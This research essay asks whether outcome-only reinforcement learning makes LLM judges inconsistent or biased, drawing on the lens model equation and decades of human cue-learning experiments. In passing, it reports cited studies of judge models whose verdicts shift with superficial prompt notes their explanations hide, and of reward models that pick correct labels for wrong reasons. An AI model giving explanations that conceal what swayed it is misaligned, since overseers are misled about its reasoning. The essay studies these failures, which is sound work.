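# Does outcome-only reward make model judgments less consistent rather than more biased?

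## What is the question, and why might reward for outcomes affect consistency?

A language model acting as a judge reads a request and two candidate answers, writes some reasoning, and names the answer it rates higher. Many developers train such judges with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's output and adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. The score is usually 1 if the verdict matches a stored label for the better answer and 0 if it doesn't. It doesn't indicate which features of the two answers should have decided the verdict.

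*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this gap. The task was to write a project description of one or two sentences. While listing its criteria, the judge model settled on completeness, although the length limit called for something else, such as precision or focus. A score of 1 or 0 does not record this mistake. If the model happens to pick the right answer anyway, training strengthens the appeal to completeness along with the rest of the reasoning.

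After many thousands of lessons like this one, a judge might become inconsistent. It could learn what makes an answer good but apply that knowledge unevenly. Or it might become biased, relying on the same poor signs every time. Psychologists who study human judgment have separated these two failures since the 1960s, and some of their experiments suggest that learning from outcomes alone produces inconsistency. We don't yet know whether this is also true of language models.

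### What judge models do

Researchers who study human judgment use "judge" to mean any person or model that turns information into a rating, a forecast or a verdict. Some judge models compare two answers, as above, while others score one answer at a time, say from 0 to 100.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *J1* that developers use these verdicts at every stage of building a model: to train it, to check its answers when it is running, and to score the benchmarks that rank finished models. Judges also choose among drafts. Hong and colleagues had a model write eight responses to each creative-writing prompt, then ran a knockout tournament among them, with a judge deciding every match.

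Model verdicts also replace human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used language models to label pairs of answers, giving them up to eight labelled examples and almost the same written guidelines as the human annotators. Labels like these are usually used to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers. Its scores are then used to train other models, so the judge's habits can affect those models too.

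*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows why it matters which kind of error a judge makes. To train a reward model for helpfulness, the developers had an earlier model compare pairs of answers and used its judgments as labels. They queried it four times for each pair, assigned the order of the two answers at random, averaged the four judgments, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. Averaging reduces random variation, and shuffling works against a preference for whichever answer comes first. Neither corrects a preference for long answers, which recurs on every query, so the developers also made sure that the chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths.

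### Reward for the final answer

*Outcome-only reward* is a reinforcement-learning reward that depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. *DeepSeek-R1* clearly explains how it works for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned mathematics, coding and logic this way.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers, with enough randomness that they differed. A program checked each final result, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer's reward with the rewards of its group:

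$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$, its *advantage*, sets how hard training pushes. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and correctness alone sets the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the first group more likely and the second less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no answer stands out from its group and the reward provides no push at all. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the correct tags. The content of the reasoning earned nothing.)

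The same method can train judges once each pair of responses has a label showing which is better. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs in which they knew the better response in advance. For ordinary chat requests, a model wrote a distorted version of the request and then answered that, which produced a plausible but inferior response. For mathematics problems, the inferior response did not reach the right result. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

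Hong and colleagues call this the dominant approach to training judges, but they object that it gives every word the judge writes the same score. In their account, a judge must both choose and weight criteria and apply them rigorously. A judge that chooses the right criterion but misreads the answers gets a reward of 0, and so does one that carefully applies the wrong criterion.

One alternative to outcome-only reward is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example texts word by word, so a good example shows it which considerations to raise as well as what to conclude. The drawback, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, is that the model depends on the quality of its examples. The developers skipped this stage for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Another alternative, a *process reward*, keeps the reinforcement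 learning but scores the intermediate steps. According to the textbook treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a reliable checker exists but don't show which step caused the success or failure, while process rewards give denser guidance but take more work to collect and are easier for a model to exploit if someone specifies them badly.

Hong and colleagues also tried a method that uses the one or two sentences human annotators wrote to explain each preference. They showed the explanation to the same model acting as a teacher, and trained the judge to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions without seeing the explanation itself. These judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than outcome-trained ones in categories such as chat and factuality, where the main difficulty is choosing the criterion. In mathematics the advantage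 disappeared, and on one of the two test sets the larger outcome-trained judge was ahead, at 87.4% against 84.2% for the best version of the new method. These results fit the idea that outcome-only reward teaches criteria poorly, but they don't distinguish wrong criteria from erratic ones, because both would lower accuracy.

### Cues and feedback

The terms for telling those two judges apart come from psychology. A *cue* is an observable feature of a case that a judge may use. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, gives the example of a weather forecaster who has to infer tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and rainfall. Physicians assessing an illness and personnel staff rating job candidates also rely on cues. Cues are fallible and tend to overlap with one another. For a model that compares two answers, the cues might include length, the presence of a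 worked calculation, a confident tone, or a factual error in the second paragraph. *Cue weighting* means how strongly, and in which direction, each cue moves the judgments.

People can learn cue weightings from two kinds of feedback. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) describes the standard experiment, in which a person sees a series of cases, each with several cues of differing value, and tries to predict a number or a category. *Outcome feedback* gives the learner only the correct answer after each case, or only whether the prediction was right. *Cognitive feedback* comes after a batch of cases and concerns the cues. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) divides cognitive feedback into information about how the cues relate to the truth (*task information*), how the learner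 has been using them, and how well the two fit together. In the paper's experiment, task information was the part that helped.

The suspicion that rewarding outcomes might make judgments less consistent comes from research on human judgment. In 1972 the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and David Summers argued that poor judgment often reflects a lack of *cognitive control*, their term for how faithfully people apply the knowledge they have. They also argued that outcome feedback does less than cognitive feedback to develop this control. A year later, they and a colleague reported that outcome feedback impeded performance in a study of 30 undergraduates, which Holzworth summarises.

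Outcome-only reward resembles outcome feedback, and the annotators' explanations in Hong and colleagues' experiment resemble task information. But people's weakness in learning from outcomes may not carry over to models. A student in one of the feedback experiments saw perhaps a couple of hundred cases and had to work out what to make of each result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or more than five million scored answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model. The model had also been trained on an enormous amount of text before the first reward, so it started with some knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

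### Three rival answers

The first possibility is that judgments become less consistent while knowledge stays intact, as happens in humans. Two runs on the same pair of answers can reach the right verdict using different criteria, and both earn a reward of 1. Because the reward is the same for both, it gives no reason to prefer either set of criteria, even though they may lead to different verdicts on a harder pair. If so, the weights a trained judge gives to cues should still be about right on average, but its individual verdicts should vary more around what those weights predict. To the extent that this variation appears between reruns, averaging several runs should recover much of the lost accuracy.

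There is some evidence that language models don't always use what they know. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios, changing one cue at a time and measuring how far the final judgment moved. Models that recognised the same piece of evidence could rely on it very differently when it competed with other cues. This doesn't by itself show inconsistency, because a model could be making a steady error, underweighting a cue it recognises to the same degree in every case.

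The second answer is that *judgments become steadier but weigh the wrong cues*. A reward of 1 or 0 strengthens whatever tends to accompany a correct verdict in the training data, whether or not it is a good reason for that verdict. Hong and colleagues note that outcome-based training is known to reduce the variety of a model's output, which narrows the range of criteria the judge tries. If this answer is right, reruns should agree more after training, the weights on cues should move away from the correct ones, and averaging across reruns should help very little.

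This answer has more direct support so far. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that reward models trained only for correct labels can choose the right label for the wrong reasons, and that their agreement with the correct rationale declined during training. When the reward also required a correct rationale, agreement rose from 25% to 37%. It is easy to find existing judges that rely on wrong cues, however they were trained. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that superficial additions to the prompt, such as a note on where an answer came from, changed verdicts, and the judge's explanation often did not mention the note. On one task in *Represented but misread* (2026), most models weighted cues in the direction opposite to their real value, though one already did so before the later stages of training.

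Outcome-only reward might also reduce bias and improve consistency together. If the labels are sound and the cases plentiful, a judge that weighs the right cues consistently will collect the most reward, and training may produce such a judge. This is most plausible in mathematics. On a 2024 competition paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Some variation between runs remained, because taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, and a vote can only help where the runs disagree. Quite possibly, the effect also differs by task, with both bias and consistency improving where one criterion clearly decides the answer, and problems arising where several criteria compete.

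### Two meanings of "consistent"

Researchers use the word "consistent" for at least two properties. The first is *repeatability*, how well a judge's answers agree when an identical case is repeated. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that people given identical cues often do not make identical judgments. The second is using cues the same way across different cases, which psychologists estimate by checking how well a single set of weights reproduces all of a judge's verdicts.

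Poor repeatability limits evenness, because a judge that gives different verdicts on the same case cannot be following any fixed rule exactly. But a judge can still be repeatable without being even. With the randomness in its output switched off, a language model will return virtually the same verdict on every rerun, yet length may decide its verdict in one case and have no effect in the next.

*Position flips*, changes of verdict when the two answers swap places, can come from bias, a systematic error, even though they look like inconsistency. A judge that always favours the first answer changes its verdict whenever the answers are swapped, but it is entirely predictable because it always gives weight to position, which has no bearing on which answer is better. Whitehouse and colleagues designed a reward to discourage position flips, which the judge receives only when it is right in both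 orders.

A judge can also be repeatable without being right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 short responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with each other. Its scores were also 23 points too high on average. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct that average error but leave the correlation at 0.275, and the scores varied too little between reruns for noise to explain the low correlation. The model was either weighing the wrong cues or weighing the right ones unevenly from one response to the next, and more reruns wouldn't show which.

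## How does the lens model separate knowledge from control?

The *lens model* is a framework psychologists built for analyzing a judge's scores across different responses. Given the true quality of each response and a list of its cues, a researcher can estimate how the judge uses each cue on average, how far that differs from the best use of the cues, and how closely the individual scores follow the judge's own average use. Rerunning the judge on the same response can't provide all of these estimates. The model's equation expresses a judge's accuracy in terms of knowledge, control and the difficulty of the task.

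### From perception to clinical judgment

The lens model began as a theory of visual perception. People can't directly perceive the size of a distant object, so they infer it from cues such as the image on the retina, none of which is fully reliable. Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist, pictured the cues as a lens between the object and the perceiver, with lines fanning out from the object to the cues and converging again on the perception. (Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider had the idea first, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, but had little interest in measurement.) The picture is symmetrical, with lines on one side showing how each cue relates to the truth and lines on the other showing how the person uses it, so the same statistics can describe both.

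Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond extended the model beyond perception research in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe one of the studies behind that step. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the researchers compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. One regression predicted the IQ scores from the four most valid inkblot cues. A separate regression for each clinician predicted that clinician's estimates from the same four cues. Hammond could compare the two regressions to see why a clinician was accurate or not. Some clinicians relied on cues unrelated to IQ, and others neglected relevant ones.

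Hammond, Hursch and Todd turned this comparison into an equation in 1964. They first applied it to a study in which three groups of clinicians, from naive to sophisticated, predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten inkblot cues. The original study had concluded that experience didn't improve performance. Their reanalysis found that the groups were about equally consistent, but that the more sophisticated clinicians weighted the cues more accurately.

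Ledyard Tucker simplified the equation the same year in *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964), and researchers still use his version. The original equation measured mismatch by comparing the two sets of weights cue by cue. Random variation in a judge's answers shrinks the judge's standardised weights, so that comparison counted some inconsistency as poor knowledge. Tucker instead used a single correlation, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights.

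### Building the equation

Suppose a judge scores a set of answers, and a researcher knows the true quality of each answer and has measured the same list of cues $X_1, \dots, X_k$ for all of them. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, start from two regressions. One predicts the truth, $Y_e$ (with $e$ for environment), and the other predicts the judgments, $Y_s$ (with $s$ for subject):

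$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e = \hat{Y}_e + \varepsilon_e$$

$$Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s = \hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s$$

The weights $\beta_{s,j}$ are the ones the judge gives the cues, and $\beta_{e,j}$ are the ones it should give them. The residuals, $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_s$, are what the weighted sums don't predict.

We rescale the truth and the judgments so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the truth and its prediction is $R_e$, the *task predictability*. It is also the standard deviation of the prediction, so the truth's variance of 1 divides into $R_e^2$ for the prediction and $1-R_e^2$ for the residual. The correlation between the judgments and their prediction is $R_s$, the *linear consistency*, which psychologists usually use to measure cognitive control. The variance of the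 judgments divides in the same way, into $R_s^2$ and $1-R_s^2$.

*Achievement*, $r_a$, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. After the rescaling it equals the average, across cases, of one multiplied by the other. Multiplying out the two sums gives four averages, with a bar for "average over cases":

$$r_a = \overline{\hat{Y}_e \hat{Y}_s} + \overline{\hat{Y}_e \varepsilon_s} + \overline{\varepsilon_e \hat{Y}_s} + \overline{\varepsilon_e \varepsilon_s}$$

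The two mixed averages are zero because both regressions use the same cues. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every predictor in their regression, and so with any weighted sum of those predictors. Each regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the shared cues, so it is uncorrelated with the other regression's residuals. This argument would fail if the researcher included length in only one regression.

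That leaves the predictions multiplied together and the residuals multiplied together. Each average is a covariance, which is a correlation times two standard deviations. Call the correlation between the two predictions $G$ and the correlation between the two residuals $C$, and the result is Tucker's lens model equation:

$$r_a = \underbrace{R_e R_s\,G}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}}_{\text{residual part}}$$

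The equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any judge and any set of cases, even if the "judge" is a thermometer. Reading $G$ as knowledge and $R_s$ as control adds a psychological interpretation, which may be wrong.

$G$, or *matching*, is the achievement a judge would have if it followed its own weighting exactly and the weighted cues predicted the truth exactly. It compares predictions rather than weights, so, as Dhami and Mumpower note, a judge can match well with the wrong weights when the cues are strongly correlated. Suppose that completeness alone makes an answer good, that a judge looks only at length, and that the two correlate at .90. Then $G$ is .90, and the judge appears to know the task. On answers where length and completeness are unrelated, the same judge has a $G$ of zero. This is one reason Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases from the population they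 meant to generalise to. For a trained model, the population may well change between training and use, so a high $G$ on the training distribution is weak evidence that the model has learned the right cues.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 human judgments. On average, $G$ was .81, $R_s$ was .80, $R_e$ was .79, $C$ was .05 and achievement was .55. By these averages, imperfect knowledge and imperfect control reduced people's accuracy by about the same amount, though the median $G$ was higher, at .91. $G$ and $R_s$ also correlated at .42 across tasks, so knowledge and control may not be independent in practice, although they are separate terms in the equation.

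### Two judges with the same accuracy

Two judges face a task with $R_e = .80$. We assume for now that $C = 0$, so only the first half of the equation matters. Judge A weighs the cues almost perfectly on average but departs a good deal from that weighting in individual cases. Judge B follows a poor weighting almost exactly.

| | Matching ($G$) | Linear consistency ($R_s$) | Achievement ($r_a$) | Achievement of the judge's own linear model ($G R_e$) |
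|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | .95 | .60 | .456 | .76 |
| Judge B | .60 | .95 | .456 | .48 |

Their achievement is the same because .95 × .80 × .60 equals .60 × .80 × .95. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank them equal.

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) analysed the substitution behind the last column. A researcher regresses a judge's answers on the cues, keeps the weights, and applies them mechanically in place of the judge. The formula always follows its weights, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the residual term disappears, which leaves $G R_e$. Judge A improves greatly, from .456 to .76. Judge B gains almost nothing, because its answers were already close to those of a formula, and that formula is a poor one. The researcher can build the replacement from the judge's answers without knowing the correct ones, though Goldberg did need the correct answers to check how it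 performed.

If outcome-only reward makes judgments less consistent, training should move a judge towards judge A, lowering $R_s$ but leaving $G$ intact. If the reward instead trains the judge to use the wrong cues, the judge should move towards judge B.

Greater consistency improved achievement in the examples so far because $G$ was positive. When $G$ is negative, the judge on balance treats good signs as bad ones, and greater consistency makes its judgments worse. On the same task, a judge with $G = -.50$ has an achievement of −.24 when $R_s$ is .60 and −.38 when $R_s$ is .95. Most of the models in *Represented but misread* had a negative $G$ on one task, so training that made them more consistent without correcting the sign of $G$ would make their judgments on that task worse.

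### What the linear model misses

In the two-judge example, $C$ was zero by assumption. It is usually small in studies of people, and many experimental papers don't report it, but it deserves more attention for language models.

$C$ is positive when a judge uses something that predicts the truth but that the regressions don't capture. This might be a cue missing from the researcher's list, or a listed cue that matters only above some threshold or in combination with another. In Goldberg's data, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality-test profiles. For the average psychologist, the linear part of the equation contributed about .24 to achievement and the residual part about .05. Karelaia and Hogarth found that $C$ averaged .03 where the experimenter gave people the cue values and .13 where people had to find or infer them. A model that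 reads two whole answers also has to find or infer the cues, and the researcher's list of ten or twenty is unlikely to cover everything in the text.

An extreme case shows how much can hide there. Keep $R_e$ at .80 and imagine a judge that is always exactly right. Its judgments equal the truth, so the two regressions are the same regression. $G$ is 1, $R_s$ is .80 and $C$ is 1, and the equation gives .64 + .36 = 1. This judge makes no errors at all, yet its linear consistency is well below judge B's .95. Replacing it with its own linear model would lower its achievement from 1 to .80. (Dhami and Mumpower describe $R_e$ as an upper limit on achievement. That is right when $C$ is zero but not in general, as this judge shows.)

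Goldberg's algebra gives the general rule. A judge's linear model is more accurate than the judge when

$$G R_e (1 - R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is what the judge gains by applying its weights consistently, and the right side is what it loses by ignoring valid information outside them.

A fall in $R_s$ after training does not by itself establish a loss of control. The model may have stopped adding up surface features and started checking whether the argument holds, which would look like inconsistency in a regression on surface features. A rise in $C$ alongside the fall in $R_s$ would suggest this explanation.

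### Constant leans and wrong scales

A constant lean like LLaMA-3-8B's doesn't show up in the equation, because it changes none of the correlations. Doubling every score doesn't change them either. EUMeTrain's *Correlation coefficient*, a training page for weather forecasters, similarly warns that forecasts can correlate perfectly with observations despite a linear bias.

The remedy also comes from weather forecasting. In 1988 Murphy set out how skill scores based on squared error relate to the correlation coefficient, partly to document the coefficient's deficiencies as a measure of performance. The decomposition takes only a few lines. Go back to the original units, and write $\bar{Y}_s$ and $\bar{Y}_e$ for the means of the judgments and the truth, and $s_s$ and $s_e$ for their standard deviations. The mean squared error is then

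$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{Y}_s - \bar{Y}_e)^2 + s_s^2 + s_e^2 - 2 r_a s_s s_e$$

A lazy forecaster who gives the average truth every time has a mean squared error of $s_e^2$. Define skill as the proportion by which a judge improves on that, $1 - \text{MSE}/s_e^2$. Rearranging gives

$$\text{Skill} = r_a^2 - \left(r_a - \frac{s_s}{s_e}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{Y}_s - \bar{Y}_e}{s_e}\right)^2$$

The final term, *unconditional bias*, is the constant lean, or level bias. The middle term, *conditional bias*, is the penalty for a wrong scale. It is zero when the spread of the judgments is $r_a$ times the spread of the truth, because judgments based on imperfect information should vary less than the truth.

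Suppose a judge's scores have an achievement (correlation with the truth) of .80, the same spread as the truth, and a bias of half a standard deviation. Its skill is .64 − .04 − .25 = .35. If we remove the bias but let the scores spread twice as widely as the truth, skill falls to .64 − 1.44 = −.80. The judge is then much worse than a forecaster who always predicts the average, even though its achievement is still .80. These differences in bias and spread matter a good deal if someone uses the score as a probability or compares it with a fixed pass mark, but not if they only want to rank answers.

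In judges that compare two answers, level bias is a fixed bonus for whichever answer comes first. If the judge reports a margin, the bonus is a constant and doesn't affect the correlation. If the judge reports only a verdict, the bonus can change the outcome of close cases, so level bias lowers achievement too.

Stewart and Lusk combined this decomposition with the lens model in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994). Three of their seven components are the two biases and matching, and the other four come from splitting $R_e$ and $R_s$ in two. They split $R_s$, on the judge's side, into the reliability of acquiring information and the reliability of processing it. A model might misjudge whether the second paragraph contains a factual error, or it might detect the error correctly but weight it differently from one answer to the next. Either problem lowers $R_s$, but better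 reading would fix only the first.

### Bias, variance and noise

In statistics, bias and variance are usually properties of repeated answers to the same question. Suppose a model scores one response many times, and its scores average 6 points too high with a standard deviation of 8. The bias is 6, the variance is 64, and the mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the same equation in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, using "noise" for the standard deviation. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting arcade, where a biased team's shots land systematically off target and a noisy team's shots scatter.

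It is tempting to call judge B the biased team and judge A the noisy one. This is only partly right.

Judge B's errors can go in either direction. If it gives too much weight to length, it overrates long answers and underrates short ones, so its average error across all answers may be zero. On each answer, though, the error is a bias in the statistical sense, because it recurs on every run. The example of a team shooting at a single target can't show this kind of error, because the error's direction changes from case to case.

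Whether a habit like this counts as bias or noise also depends on how many judges there are. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises the types of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish. *Level noise* is the difference between individuals' average responses, as when some courtroom judges give harsher sentences than others. *Pattern noise* is the difference in how individuals respond to particular cases, and *occasion noise* is the variation in one individual's responses, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. If every judge on a panel favoured a different cue, judge B's preference for length would be pattern noise, and averaging the panel's judgments would cancel much of it. If a model judges alone, the same preference is a bias. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, $R_s$ rose from .77 for the typical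 individual to .89 for the composite, while $G$ rose only from .68 to .72. Averaging improved consistency much more than matching, presumably because many of the psychologists shared the same mistaken weights.

Judge A doesn't fit the noisy team well either. Its departures from its own weighting might be random, or they might be exactly the same on every run. In the latter case a statistician would call them bias, because the answer to any given case is always wrong in the same way. Only occasion noise corresponds to variance between runs, which is also what goes into error-incoherence, the share of a model's error due to such variation. (Machine-learning researchers often use "variance" for something else again, the differences between models trained on different samples of data.)

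### Why linear consistency is not repeatability

The literature sometimes confuses a judge's reliability with how well a linear model fits the judgments. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) defines $R_s$ both as the reliability with which a judge reaches the same decision from the same information and as the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments. This may have done little harm in studies of people. Goldberg reports that in many common clinical tasks, a linear regression predicts a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability allows, which leaves little room for stable departures from the linear model. We have no reason to assume the same of a language model, which can give almost identical judgments each time it sees the same case even when no linear weighting of the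 cues fits those judgments well.

A model can apply a rule perfectly and still have an $R_s$ below 1. Suppose it passes an answer only if the answer is both correct and complete, that half of the answers have each quality, and that the two qualities are unrelated. The model always follows its rule, and every rerun gives the same verdicts. But a regression on correctness and completeness explains only two thirds of the variance in those verdicts, because completeness matters only when the answer is correct. $R_s$ is therefore .82. Omitting a cue from the regression can lower $R_s$ further. If a judge gives equal weight to two unrelated cues of equal spread, and the researcher has measured only one, $R_s$ is .71 however consistent the judge is. Late in his career, Hammond admitted that he had overemphasised multiple regression and said that the lens model doesn't require it.

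By 1975, Hammond and his colleagues had distinguished "cognitive control" from "consistency." Dhami and Mumpower explain that Hammond's group used "cognitive control" for how closely judgments follow the best-fitting model of the judge, and "consistency" for how closely repeated judgments of identical cases agree. To measure consistency, researchers include duplicate cases. One study of bail decisions gave British judges 41 hypothetical cases, including seven repeats. With a language model, a researcher can run every case again.

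Let $r_{JJ}$ be the *test–retest reliability*, the correlation between the judgments from one run and those from another. Think of each judgment as the sum of a part that the linear weights predict, a part that they don't predict but that returns on every run, and a part that is new each time. If the new part is random and about equally large in both runs, only the two stable parts can make the runs correlate, so together they account for a share $r_{JJ}$ of the variance. The linear part accounts for $R_s^2$. The full variance of the judgments is therefore

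$$1 = \underbrace{R_s^2}_{\text{linear cue use}} + \underbrace{(r_{JJ} - R_s^2)}_{\text{stable but unmodelled}} + \underbrace{(1 - r_{JJ})}_{\text{variation between runs}}$$

For a judge with $R_s = .70$ and $r_{JJ} = .81$, .49 of the variance in judgments is linear, .32 is repeatable but not linear, and .19 is random. More than three fifths of the .51 outside the linear part therefore repeats across runs, but someone who mistook $R_s$ for repeatability would attribute all of it to random variation.

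Dhami and Mumpower mention that repeatability limits control, and the split also gives the exact limit. The stable but unmodelled share can't be negative, so $R_s$ can't exceed the square root of $r_{JJ}$, which here is .90.

Averaging a very large number of runs removes the .19 and leaves the rest unchanged. $R_s$ rises from .70 to .70/.90, or about .78, and achievement rises by the same factor, about 11 percent. Replacing the judge with its own linear model would raise $R_s$ to 1. Whether that is better than averaging depends on what the .32 consists of. It includes uneven weighting, provided the judge is uneven in the same way on every run, and sound reasoning that the cue list fails to describe. $C$ helps to tell them apart, because random variation between runs can't correlate with the truth except by chance, so any valid information in the residuals must come from the stable share.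 A researcher can also add cues and combinations of cues to the regression and see how much of the .32 they explain, although with too few cases a longer list will appear to explain judgments that it doesn't.

If $R_s$ falls after training while $G$ holds up, the split shows why. If the variation between runs grew, the model has become erratic, and averaging reruns will help. If $r_{JJ}$ stayed the same, the model has moved to some stable way of judging that the cue list doesn't capture, and only comparing its judgments with the correct answers can show whether the change is an improvement.

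## What did learning from outcomes do to human judges?

From the mid-1960s, Hammond's group in Colorado and other psychologists in the United States and Sweden taught people judgment tasks. Some learners saw only the outcomes, meaning the correct answers, some received information about the cues, and some had both. Information about the cues usually helped more than outcomes did. It is less clear that people who learned from outcomes had the knowledge and lacked only the control to apply it consistently, and there is little sign that outcomes made them less consistent than they had been at the start.

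### How an experiment ran

Psychologists call the standard experiment *multiple-cue probability learning*. Holzworth summarises one that Todd and Hammond ran in 1965. On each trial, participants saw a card showing a circle with a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. They used three cues (the circle's size and the positions of the chord and pointer) to estimate a number on the back. With outcome feedback, they then saw the number and went on to the next card.

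The experimenter decides how the number depends on the cues. Suppose the cues have weights of .50, .33 and .17, and their values on one card are 6, 3 and 9. The weighted sum is about 5.5. The experimenter then adds a random amount, because real judgment tasks are never fully predictable, and writes 7 on the back. A participant who guessed 5 learns that 5 was too low. She doesn't learn whether she underrated a cue, added carelessly or missed because of the random amount. The random amounts roughly cancel over many cards, so she could work out the weights, but only by keeping track of a lot of cards.

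Some experiments moved quickly. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Castellan (1972) gave students 300 trials, with about a fifth of a second between them. In each trial, students had three seconds to respond and two seconds to look at the outcome.

People can do well at these tasks. In another 1965 experiment from Holzworth's bibliography, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The ideal weights were the ones in the example above, and the participants' own weights were about .41, .33 and .21. Their achievement was .73, and perfect use of the cues would have given .83. Their linear consistency, $R_s$, was about .90. Their judgments correlated about .85 with the best linear predictions from the cues. This correlation equals $G R_s$, because the part of a judgment that the cues don't predict is uncorrelated with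 any weighted sum of them. Dividing .85 by .90 gives a $G$ of about .94. So inconsistency lowered their achievement slightly more than poor knowledge did, and neither lowered it much.

### Outcomes against information about the cues

Todd and Hammond gave 72 undergraduates one of three kinds of feedback. One group saw only outcomes, another received "lens model feedback", and the third received both. Lens model feedback let students compare how much each cue was worth with how much they had been relying on it. It was more useful than outcomes, and adding outcomes to it did not help further.

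In the 1973 experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane, participants received the outcome after every trial, information about the properties of the task, or both. Outcomes impeded performance, and participants could improve without them. The harm came from adding outcomes to good information. Someone who knows the weights should say 5.5 for the card above and ignore the outcome of 7, because the difference is due to chance. But seeing the 7 may tempt her to aim higher on the next card, making her judgments vary for no good reason.

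Neither result, as Holzworth summarises it, separates knowledge from control. Hammond and Summers had separated the two in their 1972 paper "Cognitive control", drawing on learning experiments, clinical judgment and studies of conflict between people. That same year, they and Deane reported two experiments, with 100 undergraduates in all, on tasks with complicated nonlinear rules, where people typically do badly and improve slowly. They proposed that measuring how people acquire knowledge separately from how they apply it would explain the poor results.

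Two later studies reached different conclusions about what feedback improves. Gillis, Stewart and Gritz, working with psychiatric patients in 1973, concluded that feedback through computer graphics helped mainly by improving control, or consistency. In 1974, Steinmann gave four undergraduates outcome feedback (the correct answers), four others statistics about the task, and eight more those statistics together with statistics on their own performance. Both kinds of statistical information raised knowledge as well as consistency compared with outcome feedback, though four people receiving outcome feedback are far too few to settle the question.

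The kind of information people receive also matters. In 1965, Newton had people predict school grades from four cues, and accuracy improved significantly in the three conditions that included the true value of each cue. Nystedt and Magnusson (1973) found the same with 12 students who judged other students' achievement from five test results. Telling the judges how they had been using the cues added nothing. According to Karelaia and Hogarth, a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor similarly concluded that people learn more from information about the task than from information about their own judgments.

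This counts slightly against the idea that outcome learners lack only control, because telling them the weights shouldn't help much if they already knew them. A defender of Hammond and Summers could reply that task information improves control as well as knowledge, because explicit weights give a wavering judge something fixed to follow. Steinmann's result is at least compatible with that.

The subject matter of a task can also supply task information. Adelman (1981) varied how well a task's content matched its real structure. When the content gave no hint about the structure, people who received cognitive feedback judged more accurately than people who received outcome feedback, even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly. Chance variation in the outcomes therefore can't fully explain why outcome feedback did worse. Circles and pointers also give no hint about the structure, but a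 judge reading an essay or a medical chart usually has some idea of which features should matter before getting any feedback.

### Why outcomes might unsettle a judge

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer proposed that people learn these tasks by testing rules, which they draw from a mental ranking with the most familiar at the top. Holzworth describes five 1974 experiments on this idea, with 140 students. The rule "more of this cue means a higher number" was the most readily available and a U-shaped rule the least, and the speed at which people learned each relation fitted this ranking. When Brehmer asked participants what they were doing, their reports followed the same order. Bauer suggested in 1973 that people in such tasks look for deterministic rules, which have no exceptions.

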